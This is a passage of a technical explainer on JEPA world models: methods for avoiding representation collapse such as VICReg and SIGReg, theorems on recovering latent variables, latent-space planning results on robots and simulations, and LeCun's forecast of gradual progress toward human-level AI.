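This loss doesn't rule out collapse, because it would be zero if each encoder gave the same output for every input. In practice, training usually avoids collapse, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. Bardes and colleagues tested SimSiam, a related method that has no slow copy but also stops the error from adjusting the target side. It scored 67.9% on ImageNet as designed and 35.1% without batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values across each batch. When they also removed the predictor, it collapsed. They suspected that even successful methods collapse very slowly, because adding an explicit penalty against shrinking raised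 the score of BYOL, a method with a slow copy, from 69.3% to 70.2%.

Developers who use a slow copy have to tune the predictor's design, the normalization and α, which they often change on a schedule during training. They also get little guidance from the loss. According to Maes and colleagues, training with a slow copy does not in general minimize any well-defined objective, and Balestriero and LeCun note that the loss of recent JEPAs is a poor guide to how useful the embeddings are.

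### Penalties on variance and covariance

VICReg adds terms to the loss that measure collapse directly. Let $S_j$ be the standard deviation of the *j*-th number in the embedding across a batch, and $C_{ij}$ the covariance between the *i*-th and *j*-th numbers. For embeddings of *d* numbers, the two penalties are

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} \max(0,\, 1 - S_j) \qquad\qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

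The variance penalty *v* is zero when every number has a standard deviation of at least 1, and it reaches about 1 for a constant encoder. The covariance penalty *c* grows when different numbers carry the same information, so it counters dimensional collapse. Good results require both penalties. In training runs of 100 passes over the data, the encoder collapsed with neither penalty, reached 57.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the variance penalty alone, and reached 68.6% with both.

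These losses can be sensitive to small details. For example, the penalty had to use the standard deviation of the embeddings instead of the variance, its square. The gradient of the variance vanishes as the embeddings come together, so a penalty on the variance would have stopped pushing them apart when they were closest together.

The drawback is that researchers have to choose a weight for each term in the loss. Bardes and colleagues searched over combinations and settled on 25 for the prediction error, 25 for the variance penalty and 1 for the covariance penalty. The problem grew when researchers adapted the method to world models with actions. Maes and colleagues count seven terms in the loss of PLDM, the main example, and six weights to tune.

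VICReg also has a limitation, since variances and covariances do not fully describe a distribution. Points scattered along the two strokes of a letter X can have a variance of 1 in both coordinates and a covariance of zero, even though they fill almost none of the plane. Balestriero and LeCun use this example to argue for a stricter test.

### SIGReg and LeJEPA

Their alternative, LeJEPA, pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian. This is a round cloud of points that has the same bell-curve distribution along every direction, so it cannot be a single point, a flat sheet or an X. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so their penalty, called SIGReg, looks at one direction at a time:

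1. Pick a few hundred or a thousand random directions.
2. Project all the embeddings in the batch onto each direction, which turns each embedding into a single number.
3. Measure how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve.
4. Average the result over the directions, and pick new directions for the next training step.

Step 3 uses the Epps–Pulley test from statistics. For one direction *a* and a batch of *N* embeddings, the test computes

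$$T_a = N\int \left|\hat{\varphi}_a(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt, \qquad \hat{\varphi}_a(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t\, a^\top z_n}$$

Here $\hat{\varphi}_a$ is the characteristic function of the projected numbers, a curve that determines their distribution. The characteristic function of a standard Gaussian is $e^{-t^2/2}$, and $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If every embedding were zero, $\hat{\varphi}_a$ would be 1 everywhere and the penalty would be large. By a classical theorem, a distribution whose projections match the Gaussian's in every direction matches it overall.

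The full loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg. Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05, and the code is about 50 lines long. LeJEPA needs no slow copy, and for images it needs no predictor either, because it just pulls together the embeddings of different crops of the same picture. With a frozen encoder, it reached 79% on ImageNet, about the same as an I-JEPA of similar size, but it was easier to train. About 50 different network designs worked without modification, and the training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with accuracy, so developers can compare models without labels.

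Balestriero and LeCun also give a reason to prefer Gaussian embeddings. An encoder should be useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet, but if its embeddings spread widely in some directions and barely in others, a simple classifier will do badly at any task that depends on the narrow directions. Balestriero and LeCun prove that among distributions with the same overall spread, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes a standard measure of this error for two common kinds of classifier. However, the result concerns the worst case over all possible tasks, and real tasks are not selected to be the hardest ones.

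In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) show that SIGReg also enforces its target less strictly in practice than in theory. They created batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, confined the embeddings to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as Gaussian, and it still accepted 90% of batches when half the dimensions were missing.

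The reason is sampling noise. In the 48-dimensional case, the true variance of the projections differs between directions, and these differences have a variance of about 0.010. But the variance measured from 256 samples also fluctuates by chance, with a variance of about 0.008, so the test can hardly distinguish real differences from noise. Checking more directions does not help, but increasing the batch to 1,024 samples does, because it cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter.

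Another weak point is that the Epps–Pulley penalty barely corrects distant outliers. *QQWorld* (Yu, Hu and Xu, 2026) calculates that the penalty's pull on a stray embedding peaks at about 1.4 standard deviations from the center and is roughly a thousand times weaker at 6. In LeWorldModel's embeddings, 31.5% of points lay beyond a distance that only 10% of a true Gaussian's points would exceed. Matching the sorted values directly to those of a Gaussian cut this share to 12.3%.

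LeJEPA's claim to need only one setting is also slightly overstated. Das and Chaudhari point out that accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 percentage points with λ. In Balestriero and LeCun's own tests with four crops per picture, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 53.1% when one crop was large instead of two. This is still much less to tune than six weights, and none of these weaknesses brings back complete collapse. But they do mean that trained systems only approximate the "provably Gaussian" ideal.

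Das and Chaudhari think an isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target for the embeddings. Pulling together the embeddings of different crops of a picture makes those of ambiguous pictures shorter. This conflicts with an isotropic Gaussian, in which length and direction are independent. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately and lets them depend on each other. It matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

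### When an embedding matches the world

Avoiding collapse guarantees only that embeddings differ from one another. A planner needs embeddings from which the cup's position and tilt can be read. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that training produces such embeddings under certain conditions. They checked the proofs in Lean, assuming some standard lemmas.

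They imagine a world described by latent variables, the hidden quantities that determine what a camera sees. An unknown and possibly very complicated process turns these variables into pictures, and the encoder sees only the pictures. The theorem requires that:

- each latent variable changes independently of the others;
- the overall statistics stay the same over time;
- the next value of each variable is a function of its present value plus independent random noise.

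For the main guarantee, the variables must also be Gaussian, and each must follow the rule

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta$$

where *z* is the present value, *z′* the next one, ρ a number between 0 and 1, and η standard Gaussian noise. If ρ is 0.9, a variable keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives noise with a variance of 0.19, which keeps its total variance at 1.

In such a world, if the embeddings are exactly Gaussian and the distance between successive embeddings is as small as possible, the embedding is a rotation (or mirror image) of the latent variables. Klindt and colleagues describe this as linearly recovering them. For example, one number in the embedding might be 0.8 × position + 0.6 × tilt, and another −0.6 × position + 0.8 × tilt. The position is then 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. An encoder that only kept all the information could distort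 these quantities nonlinearly, so that no weighted sum would recover them.

The proof depends on how strongly each feature correlates from one step to the next. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the embedding has room for one feature. The simplest candidate is *z* itself, whose correlation is 0.9. Another is the quadratic feature *z*² − 1, where subtracting 1 makes the average zero. Since *z′* is 0.9*z* plus noise, the expected value of *z′*² is 0.81*z*² + 0.19. The expected value of *z′*² − 1 is therefore 0.81(*z*² − 1), which gives a correlation of 0.81. For features scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared distance between steps is 2 minus twice the correlation.

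| Feature | Correlation between steps | Squared distance between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: *z* | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic: *z*² − 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic: *z*³ − 3*z* | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Any other feature is a mixture of these and higher powers, and its correlation is a weighted average of theirs. Adding any nonlinear part to a feature therefore makes successive embeddings less alike, so training that pulls them together favors linear features. Products of two different variables lose correlation in the same way as quadratic features. With several latent variables, the Gaussian requirement prevents the embedding from using the same linear feature twice, so it has to include all the variables.

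The Gaussian is the only distribution for which this works under the first three assumptions. For other distributions, the most persistent feature still rises steadily with the latent variable, but along a curve. If a variable wanders freely between two walls, for instance, its most persistent feature flattens out near the walls. The feature can be a straight line only if the pull towards the average is proportional to the distance from it, as with a spring. In terms of the probability density *p*, this means

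$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p(z) = -c\,(z-\mu)$$

for some constants *c* and μ, and the only density that satisfies this equation is a Gaussian.

The uniqueness result concerns the world's latent variables, so it does not prove that SIGReg is the only good remedy for collapse. The argument needs only that the embedding's numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance, which VICReg also enforces. In simulated Gaussian worlds with up to 2,048 latent variables, SIGReg and VICReg both recovered more than 99.9% of the variance. A contrastive loss with a fixed temperature-like setting recovered only 57% with 128 variables.

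### How far real video is from the theorem

None of the assumptions hold for a video of someone shoving a cup. The cup and the coffee in it do not move independently. The statistics change over time, because a cup that falls off the table does not return to it. The cup either tips over or stays upright, so the possible outcomes are not Gaussian noise around a smooth path. No encoder can recover what the camera does not capture, such as how full the cup is.

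Klindt and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem with pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian that followed their rule, the angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the embedding. When they used recordings of the arm carrying out tasks, the angles never explained more than about half, so the guarantee failed even for an arm that is about as simple as a robot gets. However, with frames taken eight steps apart, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers still recovered about 80% of the variance of each joint angle.

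The researchers also proved that small departures from perfect training cause only small errors, but this helps less with ordinary video than one might hope. If δ is the amount by which training misses the smallest possible distance between steps, and ε measures how far the embedding's variances and covariances are from their targets, then the recovery error is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

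For one latent variable with variance 1, a shortfall δ of 0.02 and ε of zero, the error is at most 0.12 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 0.99, the limit is about 2, which is twice the variable's variance and too loose to be useful. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1 for most variables. Linear and curved features then fade at almost the same rate, and training only weakly favors one over the other. In the arm recordings, the correlations between neighboring frames were 0.999 or higher, and the embedding captured almost nothing about the second joint.

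Some evidence from real pictures is more encouraging. Klindt and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could read properties such as pose and lighting from embeddings of ImageNet photos. LeJEPA scored 67.7%, while DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on about a hundred times more pictures, scored 65.6%. Nobody knows the true latent variables of a photo, so this can show only that such properties are easy to read from LeJEPA's embeddings.

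The theorem also leaves out the predictor, which any world model for planning needs. In a small simulated world with eight latent variables, adding a predictor made almost no difference to their recovery. But a powerful predictor could in principle undo a distortion introduced by the encoder, and training would then no longer penalize that distortion.

### What the follow-ups relax

A later paper, *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, September 2026), drops the assumption of a Gaussian world and allows latent variables to influence one another's next values in almost any way. Its method, A-JEPA, uses actions to tell the variables apart. For example, a push that moves the cup but not the lamp shows that the two are separate. Each number in the embedding corresponds to exactly one latent variable, though possibly on a warped scale, if two conditions hold. The pictures must determine the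 latent variables completely, and for *d* latent variables there must be at least 2*d* + 1 actions that affect them in sufficiently different ways, or 21 actions for ten variables.

In simulations that met these conditions, the average correlation between each latent variable and its matching number rose from 0.86 with 5 kinds of action to 0.96 with 50. It fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues hid enough of the observations. The practical version of A-JEPA goes back to a contrastive loss, so tuning is a problem again. Recovery of the latent variables was poor whenever the weight on prediction was below 0.50, and it peaked at 0.51.

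An embedding can contain nearly all the information about a system's state without representing each variable separately. In one simulated control task, a flexible decoder could recover 98.9% of the variance of the true state from PLDM's embeddings, but the average correlation between individual numbers in the embedding and individual latent variables was only 0.485. Whether this mixing matters depends on the use. A planner that only measures the distance to a goal would get the same answer if the embeddings were rotated, but a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife would be better off with separate numbers for the cup and the knife.

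That example comes from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026), which aims to remove the leftover rotation. *DSReg* keeps the Gaussian world, where rotating the latent variables doesn't change their distribution, so it relies on which parts of the observation each variable affects. If the cup affects one set of measurements and the knife another, a number that mixes the two affects both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation in which the numbers affect as few measurements as possible. It can do this after training, without changing the encoder. The proof requires that no two latent variables affect exactly the same set of measurements and that their effects don't cancel out.

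This first condition seems hard to meet if the measurements are raw pixels. If a cup can be anywhere in the picture, either horizontal or vertical movement can change any pixel, so its two coordinates affect the same set of pixels. A system that tracked objects separately would have a better chance of meeting the condition.

A-JEPA's guarantee makes the most realistic assumptions about the world's dynamics, but it requires data that record the actions taken. Robots can log their own commands, but almost no video on the internet comes with a record of actions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover passive watching, which is how LeCun expects machines to learn most of what they know about the world.

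## How such a model plans actions

A trained JEPA can predict that a hard shove will tip a cup over. To decide whether to shove, a robot also needs a way to score outcomes and a way to search for actions that lead to good ones. LeCun's 2022 paper describes an agent with all of these parts, and researchers have since built simplified versions of some of them.

### The agent of the 2022 paper

| Module | Job in the 2022 design | Closest thing in working JEPA systems |
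|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | A trained encoder |
| World model | Predicts what actions would lead to | A predictor that takes actions as inputs |
| Cost | Scores predicted states | The distance to a picture of the goal |
| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states with their costs | The last few frames |
| Actor | Proposes actions and finds the best sequence | A standard search algorithm |
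| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand | A person |

The cost module determines what the agent tries to do. One part is a set of fixed drives, comparable to pain or hunger, which designers build in and training cannot change. LeCun also expects these drives to make the agent safe. The other part is a critic, a network that learns from stored experience to predict future costs. For example, if a fixed drive penalizes spilled coffee, the critic could learn to penalize a cup near the edge of a table, because spills often follow.

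In its slow mode, the actor uses the world model to search for a good sequence of actions. In its fast mode, a network produces an action directly from the situation, much as an experienced driver brakes without deliberating. LeCun suggested training the fast network on the results of the slow search, so that the agent would need to plan less as it gained experience.

Current systems have working encoders, predictors and search algorithms. A few small experiments include something like a critic. The fixed drives and the configurator are still mainly proposals, because the researcher does the work of both by choosing the goal picture.

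### Planning as a search

The planners in these systems use model-predictive control. They simulate many sequences of actions, carry out the start of the best one, and then plan again from what the camera now shows. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) points out that a reusable world model lets an agent plan in new situations without retraining. To get a robot to move a cup to a particular spot, the system would proceed as follows:

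1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into embeddings.
2. The planner draws a few hundred sequences of actions at random.
3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the embedding that would follow the first action. It then takes that result and the second action as its next input, and so on to the end.
4. The planner measures how far the last predicted embedding is from the goal's embedding.
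5. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and returns to step 3. It stops after a set number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

In symbols, if *o* is the current image, *g* the goal picture and *H* the number of actions in a plan, the planner looks for

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat{z}_{H+1} - \mathrm{Enc}(g) \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z}_1 = \mathrm{Enc}(o), \quad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(\hat{z}_t, a_t)$$

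Most of the systems below use the cross-entropy method for step 5. Suppose the embedding is just the cup's position in centimeters, a push of strength 1 moves the cup 1 centimeter, and the planner has two pushes to get the cup from 10 to 25.

| Strength of the two pushes | Predicted position | Squared distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 17 | 64 |
| 9 and 8 | 27 | 4 |
| 5 and 9 | 24 | 1 |
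| 12 and 10 | 32 | 49 |

The planner keeps the two best sequences and averages them, which gives pushes of 7 and 8.5. These would put the cup at 25.5, with a squared distance of 0.25, so the average is better than either sequence it came from. The planner draws the next batch around this average, with a smaller spread.

LeWorldModel, the small world model from the last section, draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. In its hardest setting, it runs up to 30 rounds and makes five predictions for each sequence, or up to 45,000 predictions per plan. This is practical only because each prediction is a short list of numbers; generating 45,000 video frames before every movement would be too slow.

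### Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories

In 2025 Meta's researchers used this procedure to control real robot arms with a system they named V-JEPA 2-AC. They froze an encoder that had learned from internet video and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on top of it. The predictor is action-conditioned, meaning it takes a proposed action as an input. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from DROID, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers gave the system no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

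This two-stage training partly solves the problem that most video comes without a record of actions. The encoder learns from video alone, and the predictor then learns the effects of the robot's commands from a relatively small amount of robot data.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in DROID, with one ordinary camera and no further training. In the reaching tests, the arm came within 4 centimeters of the target. Each percentage below covers 20 attempts, 10 in each laboratory. Octo, the comparison system, is a robot model that imitates recorded demonstrations.

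| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that the researchers adapted to predict the effects of robot actions. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos needed 4 minutes, so a task of 100 actions would take about 27 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 6 hours 40 minutes with Cosmos. The difference per candidate action was even larger, because V-JEPA 2-AC tried ten times as many candidates. It spent about 0.002 seconds on each, compared with 0.3 seconds for Cosmos.

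V-JEPA 2-AC was also more successful. In the laboratory where the researchers tested both systems, it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos failed every time with both. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every visual detail is wasteful, but the evidence is limited because V-JEPA 2-AC's developers ran the comparison. They knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and its own developers might have got better results.

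Both systems in this comparison did little planning. They looked only one action ahead, and no action could move the gripper more than about 13 centimeters. The arm made whichever small movement would bring the scene closest to the goal picture. For picking up and placing an object, people had already worked out the order of the steps, and the system received three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and then in place.

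Even so, one such task took up to 18 actions, or almost five minutes of planning, for something a person does in a couple of seconds. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The robot's base was often outside the picture, which made it hard for the model to infer which way "forward" was.

### A model that plans in under a second

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is far smaller. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours and describes each frame with 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues report that it completes a plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model built on Meta's DINOv2 encoder. PLDM plans about as fast as LeWorldModel, so the speed comes from the compact embedding, not the new training method.

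The speed did not reduce accuracy much on Push-T, a simulated task in which a dot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) later compared several systems under the same conditions, with 50 attempts each. Besides Push-T, it used OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube.

| System | Push-T | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
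| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation of demonstrations, no world model | 75% | 84% |

LeWorldModel succeeded in only one more attempt than DINO-WM on Push-T. On the cube task, it also did worse than a program that imitates demonstrations without planning. With only 50 attempts, this could partly be luck, but it shows that a world model is not necessarily the better choice, even for the kind of physical task it is meant for.

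LeWorldModel also performed worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM on the simplest task in its original tests, in which a dot moves from one room to another through a door. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg, the penalty that prevents collapse, works badly here because it pushes the embeddings to fill a round cloud with many dimensions, while the task's world has very few. But the dot's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's embeddings as from PLDM's, so the fault may lie in the predictor or the planner.

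In all these tasks, the goal was a state that occurred 25 time steps after the starting state in the same recording, while the average Push-T recording lasts 196 steps. The tests therefore included no long tasks or unreachable goals.

Small design choices can make a large difference to such results. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, by Terver, Yang and colleagues including LeCun, compares different networks, training objectives and search algorithms using simulations and real robot data. A model combining the choices that worked best outperformed DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC at navigation and handling objects. A poor result for one JEPA planner is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

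### When a short distance is a long way

A planner of this kind assumes that a smaller distance between embeddings means more progress towards the goal. Suppose a robot stands on one side of a wall, its goal is directly on the other side, and the only door is several meters to the left. If the embedding represents position, pressing against the wall gives a small distance and walking to the door gives a larger one. The planner may never find the door unless it plans far enough ahead for the distance to fall again. The robot is stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small change increases the distance.

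*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* tries to fix this by training the encoder so that distance reflects the number of steps to the goal. If *s* is a state, *s′* the state one step later and *g* the goal, the distance *d* should roughly satisfy

$$d(s,g) \approx 1 + \gamma\, d(s',g)$$

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. If γ were exactly 1, a state three steps from the goal would have a distance of 3, even if a wall separated the two by only a centimeter. The training data come from random wandering, which rarely takes the shortest route, so the loss penalizes distances that are too long much more than distances that are too short. This is a simple form of the critic in LeCun's design, since it estimates how much cost still lies ahead.

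One version also lets the distance depend on direction. This is useful when a push can move a cup from the table to the floor but not back. The researchers tested the encoders in a simulated room with a wall and a door, and in mazes with layouts that had not appeared in training.

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with variance and covariance penalties | 55% | 89% | 54% |
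| Prediction, with a slow copy | 46% | 43% | 4% |
| Steps to the goal | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Steps to the goal, depending on direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The researchers trained the best encoder in every column only on steps to the goal and added a predictor afterwards. When they trained the same encoder to predict embeddings at the same time, success fell to 61%, 85% and 43%. These are tiny simulated worlds, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that learning to predict is enough to teach an encoder what matters. The value-guided method estimates long distances poorly, because random wandering contains few examples of any particular long journey, and it is biased in environments where the same action can have different results.

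*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in LeWorldModel. When a robot moves an object, success depends on the object's position and orientation, but the distance between embeddings may not reflect either well. Reshaping the embeddings improved success in manipulation and navigation.

Better prediction does not reliably help either. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) followed models through training on Push-T. Their predictions of the next embedding kept improving, but their planning stopped improving after the first pass through the data. Over the 15 later checkpoints, the correlation between the two was −0.010. LeJEPA's training loss was a good guide to how well its encoder classified pictures, but training loss is apparently not a reliable guide to planning.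 Models are normally trained to predict one step from a real situation, whereas a planner chains several predictions together and tries unusual actions that the training data may not cover.

Goal pictures create a more practical difficulty. To show a robot a picture of the cleared table, someone has to clear the table first or fake the picture. The picture also includes details that aren't part of the goal, such as the position of the robot's arm, and these can affect the measured distance to the goal. The V-JEPA 2 paper suggests that people would more naturally state goals in words, which would require connecting the world model to a language model.

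*FF-JEPA* (2026) avoids the need for a final picture in a different way. It trains a second network on successful demonstrations of a task to propose the embedding of the next intermediate goal. The planner then only has to reach that intermediate goal. Because the system needs demonstrations of the task, it loses some of the flexibility that makes planning attractive.

### Planning at several levels

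Long tasks are difficult because prediction errors compound and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10⁵⁰ plans of fifty. Frequent replanning corrects some of the errors but does not make it easier to find a plan that reaches a distant goal.

People plan at several levels. Someone travelling from New York to Paris decides to fly, then works out how to get to the airport, and never plans the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. LeCun considers planning at several levels essential, and in 2024 he said that nobody knew how to get a machine to learn it.

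Two of LeCun's papers from 2026 report progress. HWM, the method from April, uses several predictors that cover different lengths of time but share one kind of embedding. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own embedding. The second level encodes the first level's embeddings, and each of its predictions covers twice as much time. The third level does the same with the second. Since each encoder learns to keep what its own predictor can predict, the higher levels should lose details that change too fast to predict far ahead.

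This happened in AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The robot's legs swing back and forth many times while its location in the maze changes slowly. At higher levels, the leg positions became harder to recover from the embedding, but the robot's location remained easy to recover.

Planning starts at the top. The highest level searches for a rough route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes a subgoal for the level below. If $s$ is a subgoal from level 2, the planner at level 1 looks for actions that minimize

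$$\lVert \mathrm{Enc}_2(\hat{z}^{(1)}) - s \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}^{(1)}$ is the state that level 1 predicts at the time of the subgoal. Because the comparison takes place in level 2's embedding, which has lost much of the detail about the legs, the robot can reach the subgoal in almost any pose. The bottom level produces the actual movements.

With three levels, success in AntMaze rose from 18% to 73%, and the planner used less computing than the single-level LeWorldModel. The tests also separate the effects of dividing up time and of using more abstract embeddings:

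- When Zhang and colleagues kept a single-level search but measured the distance to the goal in the third level's embedding, success was only 22%.
- HWM, which divides up time but keeps one embedding, achieved a little more than half of H-JEPA's success at three levels.

The two changes therefore work much better together than either does alone, at least in this maze.

H-JEPA was less impressive elsewhere. On Push-T, two levels were at least as good as one, but three did badly, probably because a three-level model needs long stretches of recording. Push-T's recordings are so short that it could use only 58% of the material available to the single-level model. In AntMaze, a fourth level brought no further improvement, with success at 63%. In object-handling tasks, the higher levels discarded little detail because everything in the recordings changes at roughly the same speed. For real robots,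 the evidence is that a hierarchy made plans for recorded DROID videos more accurate, which does not show that a robot could carry out a long task.

The search still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA's planner starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces these rounds with a network that proposes several plans at once, and the world model selects the best one. This is close to the fast mode of LeCun's actor, except that the world model still checks the plans.

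A planner can also shorten long plans by predicting the result of a whole skill, such as stacking one block on another. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated blocks, with one JEPA prediction for every 256 control steps, so a task of six skills requires six predictions instead of 1,536. The best version succeeded in more than 90% of tasks with up to six skills. On longer tasks, the search, not the world model, limited performance.

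That version relied on labels and rules that people had written, such as the rule that a robot cannot move a block that has another block on top of it. The best version without such labels did equally well on single skills, but its success rate on tasks combining two to five skills was only half to three quarters as high. Much of the advantage came from information about which actions were possible at each point. The model also received the exact positions of the blocks instead of camera images.

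LeCun's 2024 statement is therefore only partly out of date. In H-JEPA, the machine learns what each level should represent, but researchers still choose the number of levels and how far ahead each one predicts. A person planning a trip to Paris, by contrast, doesn't have to decide in advance that each stage will last exactly twice as long as the one below it.

### A different background color

The success rates above mostly come from tests that closely resemble the training data. In *stable-worldmodel*, published in May 2026, Maes and colleagues changed the conditions of Push-T without retraining the models. When they first took the starting positions and goals from random movements instead of expert demonstrations, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 94% to 50.8%, and DINO-WM's fell from 92% to 20%. They then also changed one feature of the scene at a time.

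| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Color of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Color of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Size of the dot that pushes | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the dot that pushes | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The background has no effect on how the block moves, so an abstract representation should ignore it. LeWorldModel kept working on backgrounds close to the original white but failed on most other colors. It did fairly well on green, perhaps because the target marker in the training pictures was green. Maes and colleagues think the model relies more on particular contrasts between objects and background than on the geometry of the task.

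This failure is unsurprising because the background never changed color in the training data, and minimizing prediction error doesn't train an encoder to ignore something that is always the same. Training on more varied scenes would probably help, as it has for other vision systems. But these tests show that predicting embeddings does not by itself make a model ignore irrelevant details. This matters for a robot in a home, which will often encounter new lighting and furniture.

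The failures are also hard to detect from the model's own prediction error. In the May tests, changing the block's color more than halved LeWorldModel's success rate. In an earlier test, its prediction error had jumped when an object suddenly appeared somewhere else, but had not risen significantly when an object changed color. That earlier result had suggested that the model was more sensitive to physics than to appearance. Successful and failed plans also had largely overlapping prediction errors, so a robot could not use a low error as a sign that its plan was safe.

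One remedy is to keep training the model while it works. A robot can compare each prediction with what actually happens, which provides new training data that needs no labels. *AdaJEPA* (2026) found that small updates of this kind improved planning under blur, noise, new lighting and changed dynamics. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) tested larger changes in conditions, including a version of Push-T that rotated the effect of every action. On that version, the model scored 0.08 without further training, 0.12 with AdaJEPA's updates and 0.49 with JEPA-TTT's more persistent training. When only the effects of contact with the block were rotated, the scores were 0.13, 0.19 and 0.62. A model that keeps training during use can recover much of what it loses, but it first needs practice in the new conditions, and a kitchen robot would damage some objects during that practice.

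## LeCun's forecast of gradual progress and the record of AMI Labs

JEPAs can so far plan short movements in simple scenes, and LeCun expects human-level intelligence to take years more research. In December 2025 he said that human-level AI was "not going to be an event". He thought the main conceptual advances might take a few years, and that at best machines would then come close to human intelligence, or perhaps a dog's, within five to ten years. It could take twenty years or more if researchers hit an unforeseen obstacle.

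LeCun had used the same phrase on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 to reject the idea that someone will discover the secret of intelligence, turn on a machine and lose control of it that day. He expected machines as clever as a cat or a parrot to come first. People would then improve them step by step, adding safeguards along the way.

### Five missing ingredients

LeCun expects slow progress mainly because several capabilities are missing and each needs its own research. In 2024 he listed five. Three are abilities he says language models lack: understanding how the world works, memory, and reasoning with planning. The other two are planning at several levels of detail and adapting the whole system to its situation. Researchers would then have to make all five work together. He thought this would take at least a decade and "probably much more", because researchers were bound to run into unforeseen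 problems.

A simple calculation shows why a list like this makes for a long wait. Suppose researchers work on all five ingredients at once, and each has an even chance of being ready within any five-year period. The probability that all five are ready after *t* years is

$$P(t) = \left(1 - 2^{-t/5}\right)^5$$

This gives a 3% chance after five years, 24% after ten and 72% after twenty. The chance reaches 50% just before year 15, although a typical single ingredient takes only five years. The numbers are invented, but the result looks a lot like LeCun's range.

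The same formula suggests that a couple of unseen problems of ordinary difficulty wouldn't add much delay. With seven ingredients instead of five, the halfway point moves from about 15 years to 17. An unseen obstacle would have to be much harder than the known ones to delay human-level AI by decades.

The calculation supports a late arrival better than a gradual one. If the ingredients are useful only in combination, a system with four of the five may do very little, and most of the improvement comes with the last. LeCun's forecast of steady progress therefore also depends on partial systems already being useful. A robot that plans a single movement but remembers nothing might still be worth buying for a factory, though probably not for a home.

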